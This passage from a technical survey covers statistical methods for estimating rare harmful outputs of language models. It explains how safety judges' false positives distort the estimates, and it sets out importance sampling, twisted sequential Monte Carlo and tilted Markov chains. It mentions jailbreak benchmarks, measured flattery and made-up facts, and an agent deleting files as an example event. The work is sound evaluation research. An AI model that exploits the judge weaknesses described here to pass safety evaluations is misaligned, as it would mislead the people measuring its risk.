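The solution is to make the output and the judge's random draw part of the sample. Each sample becomes a triple (x, y, v), where x is the prompt, y is the model's output and v is the random draw behind the judge's verdict. The score is a fixed function of the triple, so the usual theory applies again. One step of the Markov chain is then:

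1. Propose a new prompt x′ as before.
2. Draw a fresh output y′ and a fresh judge's draw v′ for x′.
3. If the new triple scores above the level, move to it. Otherwise keep the old triple, with its old score.

This chain has the right distribution because its proposals are reversible. The move from x to x′ is, by design, as probable as the reverse. The probability of having (y, v) at x and drawing (y′, v′) at x′ is P(y, v | x) × P(y′, v′ | x′), and swapping (x, y, v) with (x′, y′, v′) leaves it unchanged. Rejecting moves that end below the level therefore preserves the distribution above it, as it does for a deterministic score.

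Andrieu and Roberts (2009), in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*, analyse the same choice for Markov chains that must use random numbers to estimate their target density. If the chain redraws the random numbers for its current position at every step, it generally samples from the wrong distribution, although the error shrinks as the estimates become more precise. Reusing the stored numbers makes it converge to the right distribution, an observation Andrieu and Roberts credit to Beaumont. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014) draws the same distinction between recomputing and reusing the estimate for the current position.

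RARETRAP appears to store its responses, since its longest run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 calls, which leaves none for scoring survivors again. But because Claude's responses are sampled randomly, the run estimates the probability that a random response to a random prompt is long, whereas for the open models, which give one deterministic response per prompt, it estimates the share of prompts whose response is long.

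Storing the output makes the estimate correct but not necessarily efficient. In the example with uniform scores, once the level reaches 0.99, every proposal has a 1% chance of passing wherever the chain starts, so splitting is no more efficient than crude Monte Carlo. Splitting helps only if the neighbours of a high-scoring sample also tend to score high.

One way to get such neighbours is to redraw only part of the output. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, keep the prompt fixed and treat the completion as the sample. Their Markov chain cuts the completion at some token and regenerates the rest with TinyStories-8M, a small story-generating model. The new completion keeps the old beginning and may keep some of what made the old one unusual. They use this chain without levels, but the conditional sampler in a splitting run could use the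 same kind of move.

### The average harm rate and the share of risky prompts

With the enlarged sample, a run estimates the average of r(x), the harm rate of prompt x, over all prompts. An evaluator may instead want the share of prompts whose harm rate is at least some cut-off c. Models A and B from the opening section both have an average of 10⁻⁵, but with a cut-off of 0.01 the share is zero for model A, whose risk is spread evenly, and 10⁻⁵ for model B. The share can be at most the average divided by c, so with an average of 10⁻⁵, at most one prompt in 1,000 has a harm rate of 0.01 or more.

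A single output gives little information about r(x), which *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls the prompt's "harmful reachability". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) defines an index that compares the risk over k random outputs with the risk of the most likely output. It is close to 1 when a model looks almost perfectly safe on its most likely outputs but has substantial risk over k random ones.

Angell and colleagues report the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful. This resembles the share of requests with r(x) above a cut-off, but the cut-off is blurred and depends on the number of answers. A request with r(x) = 10⁻⁴ has a 63% chance of being counted, and one with r(x) = 10⁻⁵ has a chance of about 10%.

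To estimate the share above a cut-off by splitting, the score has to be an estimate of r(x), such as the average verdict over several outputs. Averaging k yes-or-no verdicts gives k + 1 possible scores, so it also provides intermediate levels. But it takes many verdicts to tell a harm rate of 0.01 from a harm rate of zero. At a rate of 0.01, the chance that n verdicts are all "no" is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for n = 10 and 37% for n = 100. Getting it down to 5% requires

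n = log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 299

At 299 outputs per prompt, a population of 1,000 prompts requires 299,000 outputs before the run sets its first level. Distinguishing a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.02, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 1,550 verdicts per prompt.

With too few verdicts per prompt, some prompts reach the cut-off by chance, which distorts the estimated share of prompts whose harm rate is at or above it. Suppose the cut-off is 0.1 and the evaluator draws ten outputs per prompt, so one harmful output is enough to reach it. If one prompt in 10,000 has a harm rate of 0.5, one in 100 has a rate of 0.01 and the others have a rate of zero, the true share is 0.0001. But about 10% of the prompts with a rate of 0.01 also reach the cut-off, so the estimate converges to about 0.0011. Drawing more outputs per prompt reduces this error, but adding prompts does not.

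Averaging repeated verdicts on the same output reduces only the error from the judge's randomness. If the judge consistently labels a harmless answer as harmful, more verdicts will not correct the mistake.

### The false-positive floor

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If p is the true probability of a harmful output, then

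flagged rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If p = 10⁻⁵, the FPR is 10⁻³ and the judge catches every harmful output, the flagged rate is about 0.00101. This is roughly 100 times p, and 99 of every 100 flags are false. A model that is 100 times safer, with p = 10⁻⁷, has a flagged rate of 0.0010001, which is only about 1% lower because the flagged rate cannot fall below the FPR.

Splitting favors outputs that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are harmful, so it also collects the judge's mistakes. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by TPR/FPR, which is 1,000 here. The harmful share therefore rises from one in 100,000 at the start of the run to about one in 100 at the end. The other 99 are harmless outputs that the judge flagged by mistake. Adding samples or levels estimates this share more precisely but doesn't change it. Raising the target score increases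 the share if it lowers the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR, but reduces it if the judge gives its highest scores to harmless outputs, such as warnings that quote harmful text.

A Markov chain can make the judge's mistakes look more uniform than they are. If the judge wrongly passed one survivor because of its odd format, the chain produces variations on that format, and much of the final population may have passed because of the same mistake.

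Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that judging errors inflate estimates of low rates and deflate estimates of high ones. False positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is FPR/(FPR + FNR), where FNR is the false-negative rate, 1 − TPR. The true rate of a rare harm is almost always far below that value.

### Measured error rates of safety judges

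Published false-positive rates are often far above 10⁻³. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked an automated judge made of three evaluators against 600 human labels. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbroken and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. With these error rates, the flagged rate would overestimate any true jailbreak rate below about 9%, and at p = 10⁻⁵ only about one flag in 3,000 would be correct.

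The judges used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. The developers had tuned them to miss few hazardous responses, which tends to produce more false positives. The benchmark's documentation uses the unsafe-response rates to compare systems under the same judge and warns against treating them as precise point estimates. Responses to jailbreak attempts are harder to assess than responses to unmodified prompts, so false-positive rates on ordinary conversations may be much lower.

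Even comparisons under one judge can mislead if the judge's error rate varies between models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the judge's false-positive rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3.0% for every other model. The rate also varied by subject, from 7.6% for chemical threats to less than 3.0% in every other domain. The choice of judge can matter more. *MultiBreak* (2026) scored DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B with two newly released judges, and the measured attack success rates differed by about 30%. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) labelled a sample by hand and estimated that only 14% of the outputs one judge flagged were truly harmful. Among 97 outputs on the 20 hardest prompts that this judge flagged and a second judge did not, only 2 were truly harmful.

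Some judges err mainly by missing harm. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters can agree with a frontier judge on nearly four-fifths of responses and still under-report successful jailbreaks by a factor of more than 20. The graders labelled compliant responses as evasive, which hardly lowers overall agreement when most responses are refusals. Such a judge would give many harmful outputs low scores, so a splitting run would discard them at the first levels.

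Small validation sets cannot rule out errors that matter at low harm rates. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts agreed on 91 of 100 conversations, and the automated judge matched them on all 91. By the 3/N bound, the judge's error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If p = 10⁻⁵, the FPR must be below about 10⁻⁶ to keep false flags to at most a tenth of the number of harmful outputs. To show that it is, people would have to confirm that about three million outputs are harmless, and the judge would have to flag none of them.

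### Correcting the flagged rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the equation for the flagged rate f can be solved for p:

p = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and several recent papers apply it to language-model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge is better than random guessing, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close.

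For rare harm, the correction is unstable even with an excellent judge, because the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. With p = 10⁻⁵ and a TPR of 1, if the evaluator believes the FPR is 0.0010 but it is 0.0011 on this model's outputs, the corrected estimate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the true rate. If the FPR is instead 0.0009 on these outputs, the estimate is negative.

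Lee and colleagues give the variance when people's labels supply the error rates. With n outputs scored by the judge, and m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs labelled by people,

variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

When p is small, the term with m₀ contributes most of the standard error. With p = 10⁻⁵, an FPR of 10⁻³, a TPR close to 1 and m₀ = 10,000 labelled harmless outputs, this term gives a standard error of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 32 times p. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of p would require an m₀ of about a billion.

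Without a judge, people could reach the same precision by reading ten million random outputs and counting the harmful ones, so the correction needs 100 times as many human labels as direct counting. This ratio is roughly the false-positive rate divided by the harm rate (FPR/p), so the correction saves labels only when the false-positive rate is below the harm rate. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge beats human labelling, and it reduces to roughly the same rule when harm is rare.

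Even if the error rates were known exactly, the first term, f(1 − f)/n, would remain. Because of the false-positive floor, a 10% target for the harmful rate requires a flagged rate accurate to about 0.1%. That would take about a billion outputs with crude Monte Carlo, or about 56 million with splitting that moves one sample at a time, using a continuous score and exact conditional draws.

For rare events, the Rogan–Gladen correction has the advantage of remaining valid when the share of harmful outputs differs between the labelled set and the outputs under test, so evaluators can deliberately add harmful examples to the labelled set. Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections become biased when the shares differ. Under their rule for dividing up the labels, evaluators would label about 100 harmless examples per harmful one if the flagged rate and the FPR were both near 10⁻³ and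 the judge missed 10% of harmful outputs. All of this assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both sets, which is doubtful given the differences between models and subjects in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers an alternative called PPI++. This method takes the harm rate in a sample labelled by people and adds a multiple of the difference between the rate at which the judge flags outputs in the full set and the rate at which it flags them in that sample. When p = 10⁻⁵, a sample of 10,000 ordinary outputs usually contains no harmful ones, so the estimate starts from zero and the adjustment is mostly random variation in the number of false flags.

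### Human review of the final samples

People can do more with a small number of labels if they read the outputs in the final population. If all of these outputs reached the target score, the share that reviewers confirm as harmful estimates the judge's precision, and

P(flagged and harmful) = flagged rate × precision

Wang and colleagues use the same multiplication in SCARCE, then divide by recall. Their estimate does not require the FPR. In the running example, about one flagged output in 100 is harmful, so reviewers who read 10,000 independent flagged outputs find about 100 harmful ones and measure the precision to within about 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction needed a billion labels for similar accuracy.

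The review can also show that flagged outputs are rarely harmful. If none of 1,000 independent flagged outputs is harmful, the precision is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. With a flagged rate of 0.001, the probability that an output is both flagged and harmful is then below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, ignoring error in the flagged rate.

These figures assume independent samples from the right distribution. If the 1,000 outputs descend from ten survivors through a slowly mixing Markov chain, reading them all may be little better than reading ten. Reviewing outputs from several independent runs gives more information and shows whether the kind of mistake that dominates one run also dominates the others.

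Reviewers cannot find harm that the judge missed by reading only flagged outputs. If the judge catches one harmful output in 20, the reviewed estimate is 20 times too low, even if reviewers label every flagged output correctly. Finding the misses by reading unflagged outputs is another rare-event problem, because with p = 10⁻⁵ and a TPR of 0.8, only about one unflagged output in 500,000 is harmful. Reviewing the final samples can therefore establish a lower limit on the harm rate, but an upper limit also requires a reliable TPR. Evaluators can measure the TPR on known harmful outputs, but those may be easier to recognise than the ones the model produces by itself.

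Reviewers make mistakes too, and these matter most when few of the flagged outputs are harmful. If ten of 1,000 flagged outputs are harmful, a reviewer who wrongly calls 1% of the harmless ones harmful adds about ten false cases and roughly doubles the estimate. A second reviewer who rereads only the outputs that the first called harmful would remove most of these false cases if the two make their mistakes independently, but borderline outputs tend to mislead both. *AI Security Leaderboard* used a related check, in which people relabelled every case where the judge and the first human label disagreed, without seeing the earlier labels.

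## Methods that need no intermediate levels

Splitting has to rank the outputs that fall short of the target, so tied scores can distort its estimates. Importance sampling, the main alternative, needs only a yes-or-no verdict on whether each output is harmful, so ties among harmless outputs don't affect it. The evaluator draws outputs from a second distribution in which harmful outputs are more common, then reweights them to correct for the difference.

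### Weighting each hit

Let P(y) be the probability that the model under test gives output y to a fixed prompt. Let Q(y) be the probability of the same output under the second distribution, which is usually another language model. The evaluator draws N outputs from Q and computes

estimate = (1/N) × ∑ h(y) × P(y)/Q(y)

where h(y) is 1 if the judge calls y harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the output's weight. If Q produces a harmful output 1,000 times as often as P does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is unbiased because each harmful output y turns up with probability Q(y) and adds P(y)/Q(y), which comes to P(y) on average.

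Suppose the model has two harmful answers, A with probability 6 × 10⁻⁶ and B with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶, so p = 10⁻⁵. A second model gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2. Both answers then have weight 2 × 10⁻⁵. About 500 of 1,000 outputs from the second model are harmful, and the estimate is close to 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁵. Its relative error is about 3%. Crude Monte Carlo would need 100 million outputs to match that.

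Now suppose the second model gives A with probability 0.5 but B with a probability of only 10⁻⁶. The weights become 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for A and 4 for B. The estimator is still unbiased, since

0.5 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ × 4 = 10⁻⁵

But 99.9% of runs with 1,000 outputs never produce B and return about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is 40% too low, with an apparent error of only 3%. About one run in 1,000 produces B and returns roughly 0.004, which is 400 times the true value. Over many runs, the relative error is about 1,260%, compared with 1,000% for crude Monte Carlo with the same number of outputs.

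Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts that explain the difference. If r is the probability of harm under Q,

squared relative error = (1 − r)/(Nr) + χ²/(Nr)

The first part is large when harm is still rare under Q. In the second part, χ² measures how far the mix of harmful outputs under Q departs from the mix under P. It is zero in the first example and about 80,000 in the second. An estimate of χ² from the same run is unreliable, because Q seldom produces the outputs that would make χ² large. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that Q may miss some routes to harm even when the observed hits have similar weights.

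If Q never produces B, the estimate converges to 6 × 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling can therefore also be inconsistent, because of a missing route rather than ties. One safeguard is to use a mixture as Q, drawing each output from the original model with probability 0.1 and from the second model otherwise. No weight can then exceed 10, and the squared relative error is at most about ten times that of crude Monte Carlo.

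### Altered copies of the target model

Angell and colleagues use a copy of the target model as the second distribution, with its internal activations shifted towards harmful answers. To keep the weights under control, they mix the original model's token probabilities into the copy's at every step, so that any output the original can give remains possible. They also switch back to the original model after a chosen number of tokens. Both distributions then give each later token the same probability, so those tokens do not affect the weight.

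Mixing at every token limits the weights less than mixing whole outputs does. With equal shares, no token can multiply the weight by more than 2, but 20 tokens could still multiply it by about a million. Returning to the original model early limits how many tokens can contribute.

On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 outputs of the altered copies with crude Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000 ordinary outputs. The estimates generally agreed for all five models. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method uses only whether the judge's grade reaches 0.75, so the atoms that could stall a splitting run do not affect it.

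They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or make up facts. A judge graded each answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and for coherence, and an answer counted as an instance of the behaviour if both grades were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as crude Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

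The comparison is least reliable at the lowest rates. At p = 10⁻⁴, 10,000 ordinary outputs contain one harmful output on average, so the reference estimate has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose reference estimate was zero, so a request with p = 10⁻⁵ was either left out or had a reference estimate at least ten times too high.

Estimates far below 10⁻⁴ have no such check. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimate for Phi-4 from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from zero to 0.14. An estimate as low as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² may be right, but the altered copy may instead have reached harmful outputs only by routes that the original almost never takes. Those outputs get tiny weights, so the estimate stays tiny even if the original has a more common route that the copy missed.

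Reweighting also changes how a judge's mistakes affect the estimate. Suppose that p = 10⁻⁵, the judge's false-positive rate is 10⁻³, and half of the copy's outputs are harmful, with equal weights of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The harmless half have weights of about 2. In a run of 500 outputs, there is a 22% chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one of the roughly 250 harmless ones. Each false flag adds 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate, or 400 times the true rate. The other 78% of runs give estimates of about 10⁻⁵, and the average over all runs is the flagged rate of 0.00101. Reviewers can therefore correct most of the error by reading the few flagged outputs with the largest weights. In crude Monte Carlo and splitting, the weights don't distinguish false flags from correct ones.

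Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models without a separate reasoning stage. For conversations, they propose having a second model play the user. The weight is the product of the ratios for the target model's turns, because the simulated user behaves the same way under both distributions.

### A training signal kept separate from the event

Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to build and tune their altered copies, and these are scarce when the event is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement by adjusting the weights of a copy with a smooth training signal. The signal affects only which outputs the copy tends to sample, and the yes-or-no definition of the event stays the same.

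In their main tests, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in the output. The signal is the average log-probability that the copy assigns to that token at each step. This is informative even when the token never appears, whereas the yes-or-no event would be "no" for almost every output. A penalty for departing from the original model keeps the weights from becoming too uneven.

The signal should favour every important route to the event. Samples are wasted on outputs that do not count if it is too broad, while a signal that is too narrow leaves some routes with very large weights, as happened with B in the second example. Yang and colleagues took a copy trained for one token and used it for events that allowed other tokens as alternatives or required them in addition. The error grew in both cases.

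They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and required 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs of GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 outputs after training, compared with 92 million for crude Monte Carlo. With training included, it was about 950 times more efficient than crude Monte Carlo for 50-token outputs and 1,750 times more efficient for ten-token ones. The gain stayed above 800 times at stricter accuracy standards.

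Training makes the method a poor choice for more common events. For ten-token outputs, it took 213 seconds, long enough to generate about 46,000 ordinary outputs. Crude Monte Carlo meets the factor-of-ten standard with about 3/p outputs, so training pays off only when p is below roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵. The results for events that require three words in a given order follow this pattern:

| Probability of the event | Outputs needed, crude Monte Carlo | Outputs needed after training | Gain including training |
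|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

Events that allow the three words in any order were harder, because the copy has to cover every ordering. With training included, the largest gain was a factor of 11, at a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

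The more than 800-fold gain may not carry over to harmful behaviour, because the single-token events have an unusually direct training signal and a shortcut for checking the answer. For each ordinary output, Yang and colleagues add up the probabilities that the model gave to the target token at every step until the token appears. On average, this sum equals the probability of the event. About a million outputs gave a reference value of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 0.74%, although fewer than one in 250 million outputs contains the token. These events can therefore be measured with little compute even without importance sampling. An agent's decision to delete important files has no comparable shortcut, and nobody knows how good a training signal for it would be.

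The experiment most like one with a safety judge used a simple profanity classifier and counted a score above 0.999 as the event. For ten-token outputs, the method needed 64 outputs after training on GPT-2, compared with about 35,000 for crude Monte Carlo, and 384 on Gemma-2, compared with 47,000. However, this classifier only adds up a fixed value for each token, so it was easy to turn into a smooth signal. A language model that judges the meaning of a whole answer would be much harder to convert.

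### Learning to recognise promising beginnings

Another approach keeps the original model and learns which partial outputs are worth continuing. Sequential Monte Carlo extends a population of partial outputs token by token, copying some and dropping others. In the twisted version, a learned function called a twist gives each partial output a positive number that guides this choice. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied it to language models. With a yes-or-no event, the simplest version works as follows:

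1. Extend each of K partial outputs by one token.
2. Give each a weight equal to its new twist divided by its previous one, which is 1 at the start. At the last token, use the verdict, 1 or 0, in place of the new twist.
3. Unless the outputs are finished, draw K of them to continue, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.
4. Multiply together the average weights from all the steps.

Suppose 1% of outputs begin suspiciously, 10% of those turn out harmful, and no others do, so p = 0.001. Let the twist be 50 for a suspicious beginning and 1 for any other. With K = 1,000, about ten beginnings are suspicious, and the average weight is about (10 × 50 + 990 × 1)/1,000 = 1.49. After the draw, about 336 of the 1,000 partial outputs are suspicious, and about 34 of these become harmful. Each harmful output has a final weight of 1/50, so the second average is about 0.00067. The estimate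 is 1.49 × 0.00067, or about 0.001.

A different twist would change both averages but leave the expected value of their product at 0.001, because the twists cancel along each output's history. Zhao and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased whatever the twists are. Many partial outputs can have the same twist without causing error, because the method sets no level and records no p0.

The best possible twist is proportional to the ideal score, the probability that the event will occur given the text so far. A learned approximation can be badly wrong and still serve as a guide. *Foresight* (2026), which studies rare events in simulated random processes, compares two uses of a trained classifier. Reading the probability directly off the classifier gives a biased answer if the classifier is miscalibrated, and gives no margin of error. Using it as a twist removes both problems.

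The twist is hard to train when the event is rare. Zhao and colleagues' method trains it by raising its value on the beginnings of outputs in which the event occurred, so it needs examples of such outputs. Ordinary sampling can supply them when the event is fairly common, but at p = 10⁻⁵, collecting 1,000 examples takes about 100 million outputs, which is already enough to estimate p to within about 3%. The alternative is to train on weighted outputs sampled with the current twist, but this helps only once such sampling has begun to produce the event. In *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) confirm that learning becomes hard when the base model seldom produces the desired outputs, so they repeatedly refine the base model itself.

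*Foresight* avoids the shortage by starting simulations inside the rare event, running them back to ordinary states and reversing the paths. Language models generate text in only one direction, so this method has no obvious equivalent for them.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* tests twisted sequential Monte Carlo on a small story-writing model. The estimates averaged 1.54 × 10⁻⁴, compared with a reference value of 9.06 × 10⁻⁵. The spread between runs was more than three times the average estimate, so a few large values could explain the excess. In 7.5% of runs, the estimate was zero. Estimates from several weighted ensemble versions differed from the same reference by 11% to 45%.

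Yang and colleagues tried a version without a learned twist, scoring each beginning by their smooth signal averaged over 20 short continuations. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average slightly less efficient than crude Monte Carlo. Most of the population descended from a few high-scoring beginnings. Choosing among beginnings also leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged, so a token that is very unlikely after every beginning remains hard to find. Zhao and colleagues' faster version also uses the twist to change those probabilities, and this test does not show how well that version would do.

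Zhao and colleagues also offer a check for missed routes. The average logarithm of the estimate is never above log p. Inserting one genuine random draw from the harmful outputs into the population gives an estimate whose average logarithm is never below log p. The same check works for ordinary importance sampling. In the second example with answers A and B, the two bounds on p are about 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, and the wide gap shows that something is wrong. However, the upper bound is an average over many such draws, which are as scarce as training examples.

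### Markov chains guided by a score

Dorman and colleagues do use a graded score, but without thresholds. Their Markov chain, which cuts a completion at some token and regenerates the rest, samples from a tilted distribution in which completions with high scores are more common:

tilted probability of y ∝ P(y) × exp(b × S(y))

A larger b gives more weight to high scores. If the model itself writes the new ending, the chain accepts the change from y to y′ with probability min(1, exp(b × (S(y′) − S(y)))). This probability depends only on the two scores, so the evaluator does not need token probabilities. Dorman and colleagues run the chain at several values of b and combine the results with a standard reweighting method from physics. This gives a consistent estimate of the distribution of scores under the original model.

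Ties cause no problems here, since completions with equal scores have the same tilt. Dorman and colleagues deliberately created an atom by capping one of their scores, a readability index, at 15. They did this because a few extreme completions were making the chain reject most of its proposals.

With a yes-or-no score, tilting saves no computation, because a chain that starts from a harmless completion still has to propose a harmful one by chance. This is true even at b = 11.5, which would raise the probability of an event from 10⁻⁵ to about one half. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smooth substitute score for properties that are seldom present.

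Dorman and colleagues generated about eight million completions with TinyStories-8M and reached scores whose probabilities were orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could measure with the same number of tokens. In the far tail, doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so they consider those values likely to be right only in order of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues tested the chain on five single-token events, with their smooth signal as the score:

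| True probability | Estimate from the Markov chain | Estimate from the trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The chain produced no hits for events with probability below about 10⁻⁵, although Yang and colleagues gave it 1.38 times as much compute as their own method. They add that such chains can miss the event entirely and still pass the standard convergence test.

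The comparison may understate what the chain can do, because Yang and colleagues used the same ten tilts for every event, with b no larger than 1. At b = 1, a completion becomes ten times as common only if it makes the target token ten times as likely at every step. The event with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ made up 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ of the samples, only about six times its natural share. Stronger tilts might have let the chain reach rarer events, but they would also have made it reject more proposals.

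### Extrapolating from logits

Wu and Hilton introduced quadratic logit decomposition, an early method that estimates the probability of an event without searching for it. In their setting, the inputs are random and the model picks the token with the highest logit. According to the slides for their work, *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, the evaluator collects the full list of logits for each of n inputs, chooses one important direction in the space of logits, and splits each list into a part along that direction and a remainder. Combining every part with every remainder gives n² artificial lists, and the estimate is the fraction in which the target token has the highest logit.

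With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations, so the smallest nonzero estimate is 10⁻⁸. But the method assumes that the two parts vary independently. If large values of one tend to accompany large values of the other, the estimate converges to the wrong number. A similar error can arise when GA-AMLS, the splitting method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, fits a distribution to activations.

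Later work applies extrapolation to randomly sampled outputs. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts* describes Logit Path Extrapolation, which estimates the probability of a rare behaviour in one given scenario.

### What each method requires

| Method | Examples of the event | Token probabilities | Access to the model's internals | Graded or smooth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies (Angell and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, from both models | Yes | No |
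| Trained copies (Yang and colleagues) | No | Yes, from both models | Yes | Yes, for training only |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes, to train the twist | Only for the faster version | No | No |
| Tilted Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Logit decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | No | Yes, all logits | No | No, but the event must be a single token |

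A developer can get token probabilities and access to the internals of its own model more easily than an outside evaluator can. An evaluator who can only send text to a commercial service cannot build the altered or trained copies, but can still use the tilted Markov chain and the basic form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo if the service will continue a partial answer. The Markov chain then needs a score that distinguishes between harmless answers, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo needs enough harmful answers to train on.
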